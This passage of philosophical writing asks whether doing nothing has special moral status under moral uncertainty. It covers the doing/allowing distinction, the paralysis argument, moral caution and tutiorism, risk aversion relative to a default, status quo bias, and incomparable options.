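Suppose Nadia is one of two trustees in charge of a charity's £1 million fund. She had invested the money in an oil company's bond, and the company has just repaid it into a bank account that pays no interest. Whenever this happened before, she bought another bond from the same company. Her co-trustee would buy a block of flats if she left the choice to him. If she formally declines to decide, the trust's rules require the bank to buy government bonds. Her fee rises with the fund's return, and tobacco shares have the highest expected return.

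| Meaning of "doing nothing" | What Nadia does | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping still | Sends no instructions | Stays in the bank account |
| Carrying on as before | Orders another bond | Oil company |
| Leaving the matter to others | Tells her co-trustee to choose | Block of flats |
| Refusing to decide | Sends the bank a formal notice | Government bonds |
| Setting morality aside | Orders shares | Tobacco company |

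Only keeping still requires no action from Nadia. The baseline also changes how her other options look. If the baseline is carrying on as before, buying another oil bond changes nothing, and investing in wind farms takes £1 million away from the oil company. If the baseline is keeping still, buying the bond is a new £1 million loan to the oil company, and investing in wind farms takes nothing from anyone.

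The best candidate for "doing nothing" depends on what the baseline is for. If it is the fallback for theories that can't agree, refusing to decide seems to fit best, because the trust has a rule for that situation. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also considered starting the bargaining from whatever option is best on non-moral grounds, which here means tobacco shares. If the baseline is the reference point for gains and losses, carrying on as before fits better, since people tend to notice changes from what they are used to.

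### Bennett's account of making and allowing

Philosophers have studied inaction mostly through the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Under the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, the reasons against doing harm are stronger than those against allowing an equal harm. The doctrine could justify giving inaction a special status, but only if someone who does nothing merely allows any harm that follows.

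Jonathan Bennett distinguished making something happen from allowing it by considering all the ways an agent could have moved at the time, which he called her behaviour space. As MacAskill and Mogensen explain in *The Paralysis Argument* (2019), a fact about her behaviour is positive if it rules out most of that space, and negative otherwise. To classify a result, we look for the least informative fact about her behaviour that completes an explanation of the result. She made the result happen if that fact is positive, and allowed it if the fact is negative.

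Roughly, an agent makes a result happen if most of the ways she could have moved would not have led to it. Someone who pours salt on a slug makes it die, because few of her possible movements would have killed it. But someone who jogs past a lake while a swimmer drowns allows the death. Her jogging helps explain it, but so does the weaker fact that she didn't pull the swimmer out, which is compatible with nearly everything else she could have done.

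Nearly all of Nadia's possible movements would leave the money in the bank, so if she keeps still, she allows it to stay there. Only a few sequences of keystrokes would buy an oil bond, so if she buys one, she makes the loan happen, even though she has always bought them before.

However, Bennett's test does not always classify keeping still as allowing harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* collects the cases that critics have used against him. In one, Henry is in a room where dust will settle on an electric circuit and set off a bomb that kills Bill, unless Henry moves. In another, a motion detector will set off the bomb if Henry moves at all. In a third, Bennett's own, an agent finds himself on top of someone who will suffocate unless the agent moves.

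In the last case, an assassin named Sassan shoots Victor while a second assassin, Baxter, waits nearby, ready to shoot if Sassan hesitates. Most of the ways Sassan could have moved would also have led to Victor's death.

| Behaviour that ends in a death | Bennett's test | Common judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Henry keeps still and the dust settles | Makes it happen | Allows it |
| Henry moves and triggers the detector | Allows it | Makes it happen |
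| The agent keeps still on the victim's chest | Makes it happen | Makes it happen |
| Sassan shoots Victor | Allows it | Makes it happen |

Bennett answered that keeping still is hardly ever the only way to bring about a result that anyone cares about, so people get used to assuming that a motionless person merely allows things to happen, and they apply the assumption where it fails. This could explain the judgements about Henry, but not those about Sassan, who fires a gun. Bennett suggested that Sassan at least makes Victor die at that exact moment. Frances Howard-Snyder, who devised the case, replied that one can adjust the story so that Baxter's bullet would have killed Victor at the same moment.

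Even if the test were accurate, it would give little moral reason to favor inaction. The number of other movements that would have had the same result seems morally irrelevant, and Bennett agreed. He thought allowing harm usually seems less bad because a result that most movements lead to is usually harder to avoid. When doing and allowing are equally hard to avoid, he saw no moral difference between them. For Nadia, leaving the money in the bank and moving it are about equally easy.

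### Rival accounts

Philippa Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by the agent's relation to a harmful sequence of events. An agent does harm if she starts the sequence, or keeps it going when it would otherwise have stopped. She allows harm if she fails to stop the sequence or removes a barrier that would have stopped it. Foot thought that an agent can do harm without acting. For example, an actor who fails to turn up for a performance spoils it, even if he is asleep at the time.

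Warren Quinn asked whether the agent's most direct contribution to the harm is an action or an inaction, but he counted some actions of objects as the agent's own. Suppose a passenger could stop her train before it kills someone tied to the track, but she lets it run so that she can reach some drowning people and save them. Quinn held that she kills the person, because she is using the train's motion for her own purpose. If she had left the brake alone for some unrelated reason, and wouldn't have minded someone else pulling it, she would only have allowed the death.

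Fiona Woollard developed Foot's account. On her view, an agent does harm if an unbroken sequence of "substantial facts" leads from the agent's behaviour to the victim. These are typically facts about something that happens or is present. The absence of a barrier normally isn't a substantial fact, but it can be if the barrier belonged to the victim.

These accounts classify a case from Jeff McMahan differently. A man learns that his accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to sign away 10% of the man's income to save lives in a poor village. He phones to stop the payment. Bennett and Quinn classify this as doing harm, because the villagers die as a result of something he did. On Foot's account he allows their deaths, because he removes a barrier to them. Woollard's account also classifies this as allowing harm, because the money was his. Most people agree that he allows the deaths,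 even though he acted to stop the payment. Whether an agent acts or keeps still therefore doesn't settle whether he does harm or merely allows it.

Quinn and Woollard also tried to explain why the distinction between doing and allowing matters. Quinn argued that if others could injure a person whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, his body would not really be his own. Howard-Snyder objected that this doesn't show why the line should fall there, since giving priority to rights over the upper half of the body would also give people some say over themselves. Woollard answers that owning something requires protection both from other people damaging it and from always having to use it for their benefit.

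This explanation is the best one because it connects the distinction to something people have reason to want. But it gives Nadia no special permission to leave the money idle, because the fund isn't hers and she holds it in order to benefit others.

### The paralysis argument

If doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, inaction may be far more attractive than anyone wants. MacAskill and Mogensen start from the fact that everyday acts affect who will exist. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A typical ejaculation contains about 200 million sperm, so a delay of a few milliseconds is likely to change which one fertilises the egg. A single drive has a significant chance of changing who is conceived in this way.

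The driver then helps cause everything the new person does. An average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three in every thousand accidents are fatal, so a hundred extra motorists can be expected to be involved in about one fatal accident between them. Their children and grandchildren will have accidents too. But the people who would otherwise have existed would also have had accidents, so the driver has no reason to expect that driving will cause more deaths than it prevents.

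The deaths and rescues don't cancel out, at least for someone who accepts the usual constraints on harming. To show this, MacAskill and Mogensen describe a pair of magic dice. Anyone who rolls them gets $1. A low roll saves a life and a high roll kills someone, and neither is more likely as far as the player knows. It seems clear that nobody should roll them.

This verdict also relies on the Harm Benefit Asymmetry, the principle that the reasons against harming people are stronger than the reasons to give them equal benefits. The same principle explains why most people think it is wrong to drive over one person on the way to rescuing five.

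The argument also needs actively benefiting people to count for no more than allowing them to benefit. Suppose a theory scores killing someone at −10, letting someone die at −1, and a life saved at 1, whoever saves it. If driving and staying at home are each equally likely to lead to a death or a rescue, their values are:

*Driving: 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 1 = −4.5*

*Staying at home: 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0*

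If saving a life oneself scored 10, driving would also be worth 0 and the argument would fail. But that scoring absurdly implies that someone with a single vial of medicine should use it to save one person, for a score of 10, rather than let someone else use it to save five, for a score of 5.

The driver's groceries can't make up the difference, because the unforeseeable effects of her trip continue for as long as there are people. Saving a child's life has even larger effects, since the child may have descendants. MacAskill and Mogensen conclude that someone who accepts both principles should do as little as possible. They offer this conclusion as a reason to doubt the principles, or at least the way philosophers usually state them, rather than as a recommendation.

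### Ways out of paralysis

MacAskill and Mogensen reject two possible replies: that the driver isn't responsible for effects she can't foresee, and that she isn't responsible for what other people choose to do. Even if it were acceptable to ignore a small enough chance of killing one person, it wouldn't be acceptable to ignore the same chance of killing a million. Selling weapons to a murderous dictator seems wrong even though the dictator does the killing and would otherwise buy the weapons elsewhere.

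A person can still do harm when the causal chain is long and obscure. If someone presses the button on a magician's machine and a member of the audience dies as a result, they have killed that person, even if the machine contains millions of unknown mechanisms.

Another reply draws on Bennett's account. If someone sits still for the rest of her life, history will take a course it would not have taken otherwise, so on his test she makes that course happen and has no reason to prefer sitting still. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that she might still merely allow each event within that course. Suppose sitting still would lead to three events, and every alternative would lead to exactly two of them, with each pair equally common. Each event would then happen under two thirds of the alternatives, although only sitting still would lead to all three. Their answer is therefore possible, but if conceptions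 are as sensitive to small disturbances as MacAskill and Mogensen assume, many individual deaths may also depend on exactly what she does.

In *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, Unruh (2020) doubts that this reply would help much anyway. If staying still also counted as doing harm, every option would do harm, and the agent would presumably have to minimise it. She might then have to devote her life to the distant future.

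Another proposal, which *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) credits to David O'Brien, limits the constraint to harms that an agent intends or uses as a means. Someone who drives to the shops doesn't intend anyone's death, so the constraint doesn't forbid the trip. But someone who drives over one pedestrian to rescue five people doesn't intend the pedestrian's death either, and most people who accept constraints on harming want to forbid driving over the pedestrian.

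In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), Unruh explores her own solution, that doing harm is no harder to justify than allowing it when, judged in advance, the behaviour doesn't increase anyone's risk of harm. The trip to the supermarket is as likely to protect any given person as to injure them, so the constraint gives the driver no special reason to stay at home. But the pedestrian's risk rises sharply when the rescuer drives towards him.

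MacAskill and Mogensen had already objected to a similar view, using a case from Frances Kamm. A community could buy an ambulance programmed to run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a greater number of patients on board. If everyone is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, the ambulance improves everyone's chances, but MacAskill and Mogensen think it would still be wrong to buy it. The magic dice raise a similar difficulty for Unruh's principle. If everyone is equally likely to be the person killed or saved, rolling the dice raises nobody's risk, so the principle provides no special reason to refuse the dollar.

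These drawbacks are real, but they are easier to accept than paralysis. A community that bought the ambulance could defend its choice to every member beforehand, while someone who stayed motionless for life could not tell anyone that she had made them safer.

*Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* raises a different objection to the argument. Having a child also causes countless unforeseeable harms and benefits, yet few people who believe in constraints on harming conclude that having children is wrong. Perhaps the benefits of ordinary lives outweigh the harms even when harms get extra weight. This may be true of the lives an act creates, but it doesn't resolve the problem of the deaths and rescues. The expected numbers of deaths and rescues are equal, so any extra weight on killing counts against the act.

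The same post compares the driver to someone who unknowingly delays a bank robber in traffic. The robbery happens a few minutes later and unfolds differently, but the delay doesn't harm the bank's customers. The comparison works less well for road deaths, because a different driver may kill someone who would otherwise have lived.

MacAskill and Mogensen favour a different response. Someone who works to prevent human extinction or limit climate change is aiming at benefits in the distant future, which may be large enough to outweigh the unforeseeable harms. But this would permit only a life devoted to such work, and perhaps not even that. An act that makes a long human future more likely also makes a long future full of suffering more likely, and if harms count for much more than benefits, that risk could rule the act out.

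### Moral reasons or practical ones

All these arguments assume that an agent can always do nothing. One objection is that things change while she waits. If a farmer leaves his barn unpainted for ten years, the bare wood will weather. After a year of 3% inflation, Nadia's £1 million will buy only what about £971,000 buys today. Doing nothing always means letting some particular course of events happen, and it is easy to forget to work out what will be lost as a result.

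This is good advice, but inaction still has advantages. It usually takes little effort, leaves people with resources for later, and attracts little blame. A hundred commuters can walk past a homeless man who is asking for money, and no one will single out any of them for blame, while a commuter who stops to talk takes on some risk and responsibility.

Doing nothing often saves time or money, which is a practical reason for it. Many moral theories give weight to an agent's own interests, and on those theories the saving is a moral reason too. But then it already forms part of the option's choiceworthiness, like any other saving, and doesn't need a special rule. The saving also varies from case to case. Stopping the payment to the village takes one phone call, while letting it go through would cost the man a tenth of his income.

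Avoiding blame is a weaker reason. The homeless man needs help just as much whether one person ignores him or a hundred do. The lack of blame might be evidence that walking past is permissible, or it might only mean that nobody knows whom to blame. People can also be blamed for inaction, as the charity could reasonably complain if Nadia left its money idle for years.

Henning (2025), in *Killing, letting die, and normative inertia*, tries to derive a moral conclusion from a practical reason. He argues that because deliberation takes effort, rational people should change course only when the change is an improvement. Suppose a trolley is about to kill one person, and a switch would send it towards a different person. Neither death is better, so under this practical rule the agent should leave the switch alone.

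Henning adds that using the switch would be morally wrong, and not just irrational, because it is wrong to treat one person's life as worth less than another's. If someone who changes course only for the better redirects the trolley, she treats the second person's death as the better result. This reasoning also applies if she set the trolley going herself, a case that the distinction between doing and allowing does not explain well.

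The moral conclusion depends on the premise about the value of lives, so it doesn't extend to every choice between equally good options. Henning also says that his account doesn't make letting people die less serious in general. If the switch could send the trolley down an empty track, leaving it alone would be as impermissible as sending it towards the second person. His practical rule doesn't favour doing nothing as such either. Nadia's established course is arguably to buy another oil bond, which requires her to act. The rule favours that course only over options that are no better.

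## Whether abstaining is the morally safe choice

Unlike Henning's rule, a more familiar argument supports abstaining from an act even when the agent wants to do it and thinks it is probably permissible. On this argument, if the act may be gravely wrong and refraining is surely permissible, she should refrain, because acting would be a serious, avoidable moral risk. The case against the diner's steak is one example.

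### Safer and more probable opinions

Catholic theologians had names for the main positions on moral risk. The Jansenists' strict view was a form of tutiorism, from the Latin *tutior* ("safer"), which requires someone in doubt to take the morally safer course. Probabilism permits people to follow any opinion with respectable backing, such as the approval of a recognised Doctor of the Church, even if the opposite opinion has more support. The Spanish theologian Bartolomé de Medina (1527–1581) advanced this view, and many Jesuits defended it. Probabiliorism lies between the two and requires people to follow the better-supported opinion. When there are only two options, it resembles My Favourite Option.

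Probabilism became popular in the early seventeenth century, when people could use it to defend almost any position. Blaise Pascal attacked it in his *Provincial Letters* for encouraging moral laxity. Tutiorism has the opposite fault of being too strict. Moller (2011) points out in *Abortion and Moral Risk* that a ban on all moral risk would require people to make enormous sacrifices to avoid a tiny chance of a trivial wrong.

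Tutiorist reasoning still appears in Catholic teaching on abortion. MacAskill quotes Pope John Paul II, who wrote that the mere probability that an embryo is a person would be enough to justify a clear ban on killing it.

### Modern versions

Moller thinks this Catholic argument is mistaken about what is uncertain. Knowing what a fetus is would not settle whether killing it is wrong, so the doubt must extend to moral principles. A fetus might be a human being and still lack the rights of a person, and Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that abortion can be permissible even if the fetus has those rights.

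Moller illustrates this with the argument that killing is wrong because it deprives the victim of a valuable future, and that abortion does the same to a fetus. One reply is that the fetus is not the same individual as the later child, so it does not lose the child's future. Another is that a woman may stop supporting the fetus with her body. But these replies depend on the answers to hard questions about personal identity and how much one must sacrifice for a stranger. He thinks that even someone who finds the replies convincing should admit a real chance of error.

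To show that such a chance matters, he describes Frank, the dean of a medical school, who must choose between two research plans. All ten members of his ethics committee are sure plan B is permissible. Four think plan A would be a moral catastrophe, and the other six think it is fine. Frank chooses plan A because it involves slightly less paperwork. His choice seems wrong even though plan A is probably permissible.

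Moller concludes that most women have a moral reason to avoid abortion, though not always a decisive one. The strength of that reason depends on how likely abortion is to be wrong, how wrong it would be, how much refraining would burden the woman, how responsible she is for facing the choice, and whether refraining carries a moral risk of its own.

Guerrero (2007), in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, defends a narrower principle about killing. Someone who knows that she can't tell whether a living thing has significant moral status is blameworthy if she kills it, unless she believes that something of substantial moral importance compels her to. In his example, Douglas thinks hard about whether pigs have such status and can't decide. He kills one for dinner because he likes the taste, although he would enjoy other food. Guerrero thinks Douglas is blameworthy even if pigs turn out not to have that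 status.

The exception allows someone to kill an organism of unknown status if the only alternative is to kill a human infant. But the principle covers only killing, so it treats inaction as safer from the start. If the pig were drowning and Douglas could easily save it, the principle would not require him to help, even though he would be just as unsure about its status.

Matheson (2021), in *Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement*, states a more general principle. Suppose someone has considered whether an act is a serious moral wrong, and her evidence requires her either to believe that it is or to suspend judgement. If she also knows that refraining is not wrong, she ought to refrain. In his example, Vlad is about to crush a car at a junkyard when one friend screams that her daughter has climbed inside, while another is quite sure that the girl isn't there. Vlad knows that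 waiting is not wrong, so it would be wrong for him to crush the car, even if it is empty.

Vlad is uncertain about a fact, so his case supports caution about moral doubt only if factual and moral uncertainty should be treated the same way. Weatherson denies that they should. Matheson's principle is at least more moderate than a rule Lockhart considered, that an agent should choose an act with the highest probability of being right. If one act is 93% likely to be permissible and another 89%, Lockhart's rule forbids the second, but Matheson's does not, because 89% is too high to justify suspending judgement.

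The principle still has wide effects because Matheson thinks that people who know the experts are deeply divided on a moral question should suspend judgement about it. For example, experts disagree about whether eating meat is seriously wrong, but hardly any of them think it is wrong to eat something else.

### When refraining is not safe

The argument from moral risk needs two premises about the moral theories in which the agent has some credence. At least one of these theories must imply that the act is gravely wrong, and all of them must permit refraining. If both premises are true, she can avoid any chance of wrongdoing by refraining.

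The word "every" makes the second premise very demanding, because even a small credence in one theory that condemns refraining makes it false. Matheson relaxes it by requiring only that the agent know refraining is permissible. Moller relaxes it further by subtracting the moral risk of refraining from that of acting. His version applies to more cases, but the agent must estimate the stakes on both sides, much as she would under MEC.

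Neither premise requires refraining to be inaction. Matheson applies his principle to people who keep money that they could give to charity. Experts disagree about whether keeping it is seriously wrong, but nearly all agree that giving more is permissible. If Singer may be right, the safe course is to give the money rather than do nothing. Matheson concludes that people should keep giving until it becomes controversial whether giving more would be wrong. He expects this point to come well before the one in Singer's original argument, where giving more would harm the giver as much as it helped anyone else.

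In many other disputes, every option carries a serious risk. Moller gives the example of euthanasia for an infant who is suffering horribly and will soon die. Killing the infant may be gravely wrong, but so may letting the suffering continue. He also doubts that his argument about abortion applies to the law. A legislator who votes for a ban imposes heavy burdens on many women, which would be deeply wrong if abortion is permissible.

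Barry and Tomlin (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and permissibility*, describe a case in which ten people are drowning. Sue can save all ten by killing a bystander, save eight by mildly harming him, or leave him alone and let all ten drown. She is evenly divided between a form of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and a theory that gives great weight to not harming people. A permissible option scores 0 and a wrong one scores less than 0.

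| | Consequentialism | Theory against harming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one, save ten | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| Mildly harm one, save eight | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Leave the bystander alone | −20 | 0 | −10 |

No option is permissible on both theories, so the argument from moral risk doesn't apply, and doing nothing is no safer than killing the bystander. Barry and Tomlin think Sue should mildly harm him, although she is certain that this is wrong.

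Deciding whether to have a child raises the same difficulty. Howdle (2022), in *What If You Aren't Sure What's Moral?*, imagines someone who wants a child and is nearly certain that creating a happy person would be a serious moral good. She also has a credence of less than 0.01 in a form of anti-natalism on which having a child would start a chain of suffering lasting millennia. Remaining childless is the safe choice if none of her theories requires her to have children. But if she also has some credence in a duty to create happy lives when doing so takes little sacrifice, remaining childless is risky too.

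MEC can weigh the two risks, but it doesn't always favour abstaining. Suppose having the child is worth 10 on the theories to which she gives a credence of 0.99, and remaining childless is worth 0 on every theory. If having the child is worth −500 on anti-natalism, its expected choiceworthiness is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9, so she should have the child. If it is worth −1,000, the total falls to −0.1, so she should remain childless. Anti-natalism also affects the argument about abortion, because it implies that continuing a pregnancy may be wrong. Someone with any credence in it therefore can't treat continuing as certainly permissible.

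Even the case for avoiding meat is complicated. In a 2012 post on moral uncertainty, MacAskill treated the practical implications as fairly clear for meat, abortion and luxury spending. By 2019 he thought philosophers had drawn these implications too simply. One reason is that moral issues interact, so a choice that looks safe on one issue can be morally worse on another. The other is that there are several reasonable ways to compare the stakes across theories, and the conclusion often depends on which one people use.

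MacAskill's calculation about diet illustrates the interaction. In 2016, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that about $3,200 could do as much good as saving a life in a poor country. If a strictly vegetarian diet costs an extra $1.53 a week, the extra spending adds up to about that amount over 40 years. Vegetarian food is often cheaper than meat, but MacAskill points out that no diet is cheaper than eating whatever costs least. On Singer's view, then, strict vegetarianism could mean failing to save a life. This moral risk applies only to diners who would give the savings away.

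### When the safe option asks too much

Even when one option is permissible on every theory, requiring it can seem wrong. Barry and Tomlin imagine that Sue has received $30,000. She is 99% sure that she may do as she likes with it, and gives 1% credence to Singer's view that she must give it all away. She thinks that keeping it would be only a minor wrong even if Singer is right. Giving it all away is the only option that both views permit, so a rule that always prefers options certain to be permissible would require her to do so, to avoid a 1% chance of a minor wrong.

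Such a rule can also require drastic action. Suppose one theory says that Sue must visit a sick friend this afternoon, another says that she must visit a lonely stranger, and each considers it a minor wrong to make the other visit instead. Both theories would let her skip the visits to donate a kidney. Donating is the only option certain to be permissible, so the rule requires it, although neither theory does. This is a milder version of a case from Barry and Tomlin.

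They trace the problem to judging options one at a time. On a theory that says Sue's money is hers to spend, she does nothing wrong by giving it all away, but she should have a choice. They therefore propose scoring whole sets of permitted options. Under each theory, a set's score is the average score of its options, since the agent will take only one of them, minus a penalty if the set leaves her too little freedom. The agent then weights these scores by her credence in each theory, and every option in the set with the highest total is permissible for her.

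In one example, a strict theory scores option A at 0, B at −1 and C at −20, and gives no weight to freedom of choice. A permissive theory allows all three options and counts smaller sets of options as worse.

| Permitted options | Strict theory (0.40) | Permissive theory (0.60) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −10 | −6.0 |
| A and B | −0.5 | −2 | −1.4 |
| A, B and C | −7 | 0 | −2.8 |

The agent may choose A or B. She may take a small risk of a minor wrong to gain some freedom, but not a large risk of a grave one. Barry and Tomlin expect that Sue may choose among a range of donations from her $30,000 but may not keep all of it. The moral marketplace leads to a similar result in Nets or Wheels.

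The result is attractive, but averaging makes it depend on how the agent counts her options. Suppose A comes in 98 equally acceptable versions, making 100 options. The strict theory's average for the full set is then −21/100 = −0.21, and the set's total is about −0.08. If the permissive theory still subtracts 2 points for leaving out C, the set without C scores about −1.2. C is therefore permissible, although the agent has a credence of 0.4 that it is gravely wrong. The extra versions of A reduce C's effect on the average without making C less likely to be wrong or the wrong less serious. Barry and Tomlin also admit that their proposal needs an exchange rate between wrongdoing and lost freedom, as well as the usual comparisons between theories.

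Matheson considers a different case in which caution is too demanding. In a society whose moral experts are divided over whether interracial marriage is seriously wrong, someone who knows that staying single is permissible would have to give up marrying the person he loves. Matheson first replies by accepting this and blaming the society's poor moral thinking. Like the verdict that Bob should break his promise to his daughter, this reply lets other people's prejudice limit what a person may do.

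Matheson's other reply is to apply the principle only when refraining places no morally significant burden on the agent. This reply is much better, though it changes what the principle implies. Most people could still avoid meat and give more to charity without such a burden. Pregnancy plausibly involves one, so the weaker principle no longer supports a general case against abortion.

### Measuring risk from inaction

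So far, moral risk has meant the chance of doing wrong. An agent may also worry about making things worse, and she then needs something to compare the result with. Difference-making risk aversion is caution about the difference between what happens if she acts and what would have happened under some default, usually doing nothing. For an option A and a default D, a simple version is:

*Score(A) = expected value of u(value of A − value of D)*

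The function *u* gives losses more weight than equal gains. In the following case it leaves gains as they are and doubles losses.

An official looks after a lifeboat on the north beach. One swimmer will get into trouble today, equally likely on the north or the south beach, and the boat will save the swimmer only if it is on the same beach. Keeping the boat in the south also brings a small benefit of 0.2, wherever the swimmer is.

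| | Swimmer in the north | Swimmer in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the boat in the north | 1 | 0 |
| Move it to the south | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Difference | −0.8 | +1.2 |

Moving the boat scores 0.5 × 2 × (−0.8) + 0.5 × 1.2 = −0.2, and leaving it scores 0. Under this rule, the official should therefore leave it, although the chance of a rescue is the same on either beach and the south offers an extra benefit. If the boat had started in the south, moving it north would have scored 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 2 × (−1.2) = −0.8, so the rule favors leaving the boat on whichever beach it starts.

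A consequentialist has no reason to give the default this power, because she cares only about results, and doing nothing has results like any other option. If the south beach offers better prospects, where the boat was this morning doesn't change that.

Treating inaction as the default can also protect other people's reckless plans. Suppose a donor can fund a risky project, which is equally likely to be worth 100 or −90, or a safe one worth 10. If losses relative to funding neither count double, the risky project scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 2 × (−90) = −40, so the donor should choose the safe one. But suppose she has already chosen the risky project, and a colleague who weighs losses the same way could persuade her to switch. If the colleague does nothing, the risky project goes ahead. Compared with that, persuading her would lose 90 if the project would have succeeded and gain 100 if it would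 have failed, so it also scores −40. The colleague should therefore say nothing, even though the safe project is better on average and carries no risk.

Nearly every act may save some people and lead to the deaths of others in ways we can't predict. Under difference-making risk aversion, the losses count double, which also pushes a consequentialist towards the paralysis that MacAskill and Mogensen derived from constraints on harming.

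One way to remove the bias towards the default is to measure each comparison in both directions and subtract. Moving the boat south then scores −0.2 − (−0.8) = 0.6, which favours the south wherever the boat starts. But when losses count double and there are only two options, the result is always three times the difference in expected value, so the method removes the caution about losses too. Another way is to treat each option as the default in turn and add up the scores, but then an irrelevant third option can change how two others compare, as the rat research did in Abdullah's case.

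Someone who draws a moral distinction between doing and allowing harm can give a better reply: saving one swimmer doesn't cancel a harm she does to the other, because they are different people. This gives her a reason, which a consequentialist lacks, to treat inaction as the default.

But her reply does not support the rule as it stands, because the rule doubles every loss relative to inaction, whether the agent does the harm or allows it. On Foot's account, moving the boat only removes a barrier to the northern swimmer's death, so the official would allow that death, just as she would allow the southern swimmer's by leaving the boat alone. A theory that distinguishes doing from allowing can give extra weight to the harms an agent does. Building that weight into the agent's attitude to risk would also apply it to harms she merely allows and impose it on theories that reject the distinction.

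In *Reasons and caution in moral deliberation*, Steele (2023) doubts more generally that risk aversion, in the ordinary sense, is a convincing moral reason. She accepts caution as a reason if it only means describing and valuing the consequences correctly, but considers it a trivial one.

### Status quo bias and the reversal test

The feeling that inaction is safe may also come from status quo bias, the tendency to prefer a state of affairs because it already exists. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, describes the usual experiment. Researchers give one group a set of options, with none presented as the status quo. They give other groups the same options but tell each group that a particular one is already in place. People choose an option significantly more often when it is presented as the status quo. The merits of the options can't explain the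 difference, since every group gets the same ones.

William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser found this effect even for the colour of a new car, when the experimenters had picked the status quo colour arbitrarily. Researchers have also found it in decisions about investments, electricity supply and university health plans. Nebel lists several possible causes. People may weigh losses more heavily than gains, or they may judge harmful acts more severely than harmful omissions. These causes can bias people toward different choices when they have to act to keep things as they are, as Nadia does when she renews the oil bond.

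Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test in 2006 to detect irrational preference for the status quo. Under the test, someone who opposes both increasing and decreasing a quantity should explain why the present amount is better than more or less. Bostrom and Ord applied the test to people who oppose technologies for raising human intelligence. Most of them would also oppose lowering intelligence, but it would be a surprising coincidence if the present level were exactly right.

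The test could apply to a donor who gives 5% of her income and thinks that any change would be too risky. Giving more might wrong her family, and giving less might be wrong if Singer is right. Those risks explain why she should give some middle amount, but not why it should be 5%. She might have a good reason for that figure, such as a lease she signed expecting to give that much. Losses from changing course, uncertainty about the alternatives and the effort of deciding again can all justify not changing. If none of these applies, she has grounds to suspect a bias.

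Failing the test is evidence of bias but doesn't prove it. The test also requires a quantity that can increase or decrease, so it is little help to someone like Vlad, who only has to decide whether to crush a car.

### Keeping what is already valuable

Nebel thinks a preference for the status quo can be fully rational in some cases. He relies on G. A. Cohen's principle that people have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with something equally good or better. In the Book of Job, Job loses his children and later has ten more, but it would be strange to tell him that the new children make up for the loss. Nebel thinks valuing something can be like loving a person, because the attachment is to that particular thing and not just to its good qualities.

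This gives opponents of intelligence enhancement a possible answer to the reversal test. A large increase or decrease in intelligence might destroy a valuable way of life, so opponents have some reason to resist both. Nebel accepts that the benefits of enhancement might outweigh that reason.

Cohen's principle is plausible for people, works of art and some traditions, but it doesn't support a general preference for the status quo. Nebel considers a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right at no cost and with no accidents. Many people would see no reason to keep driving on the left just because Britain already does. Cohen's principle also gives no reason to keep an injustice in place, or to leave Nadia's money in a bank account that nobody values for its own sake.

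Preserving something can also require action. A guard who discovers a fire in a museum has reason to carry the paintings out, because if he does nothing, he will lose the things that Cohen's principle gives him reason to keep.

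## Whether to do nothing when no option is better

An agent can weigh every reason for caution and still find that no option is best. Sometimes the leading options are exactly tied. At other times, neither is better but they are not equally good either, so her combined ranking has a gap. She must still choose, and doing nothing may seem the natural choice.

### How gaps arise

Suppose Ingrid manages a nature reserve where deer starve in hard winters. She can feed them, remove the wolves that hunt them, or leave the animals alone, as she does now. She takes seriously both a theory on which only animals' welfare counts and a theory on which people should not interfere with wild animals. Value under both theories can be measured in the same unit, but Ingrid can't settle on a credence in the welfare theory. Her evidence rules out anything below 0.4 or above 0.7, and picking any one credence within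 that range would be arbitrary.

| | Welfare theory | Non-interference theory | Expected value at 0.4 | Expected value at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed the deer | 10 | −10 | −2 | 4 |
| Remove the wolves | 11 | −20 | −7.6 | 1.7 |
| Leave them alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feeding the deer is better than leaving them alone if her credence is above 0.5 and worse if it is below. Her credence range includes values on both sides of 0.5, so the two options are incomparable for her. They aren't tied, because any improvement to one option would break a tie. If cheaper hay made feeding better by 1 on both theories, its expected value would still range from −1 to 5, and the options would remain incomparable. Vague credences don't always make options incomparable, though. Feeding beats removing the wolves throughout her range, by 5.6 at one end and 2.3 at the other.

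Gaps can also arise when theories share no unit, or when a theory itself treats options as incomparable. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate what they call mild incomparability with Joseph Raz's example of choosing between becoming a clarinettist and becoming a philosopher. Being an outstanding clarinettist may be better than being a mediocre philosopher, but excellent careers in the two fields are incomparable. On a theory with radical incomparability, two kinds of value can never be traded against each other.

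### How one theory can spread its gaps

To combine such theories with others, MacAskill and his co-authors suggest considering every way of assigning numbers to the options that respects the comparisons each theory does make. One option is more appropriate than another only if it has higher expected choiceworthiness under every such assignment. When the incomparability is mild, most pairs of options stay comparable.

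Radical incomparability is more troublesome. In one example, an agent has a credence of 0.9999 in utilitarianism and 0.0001 in a theory on which one person's welfare can never be compared with another's. She can save a hundred lives, cure a different person's headache, or do nothing. On utilitarianism, these options are worth 1,000,000, 1 and 0 respectively. On the other theory, both ways of helping are better than doing nothing, but neither is better than the other.

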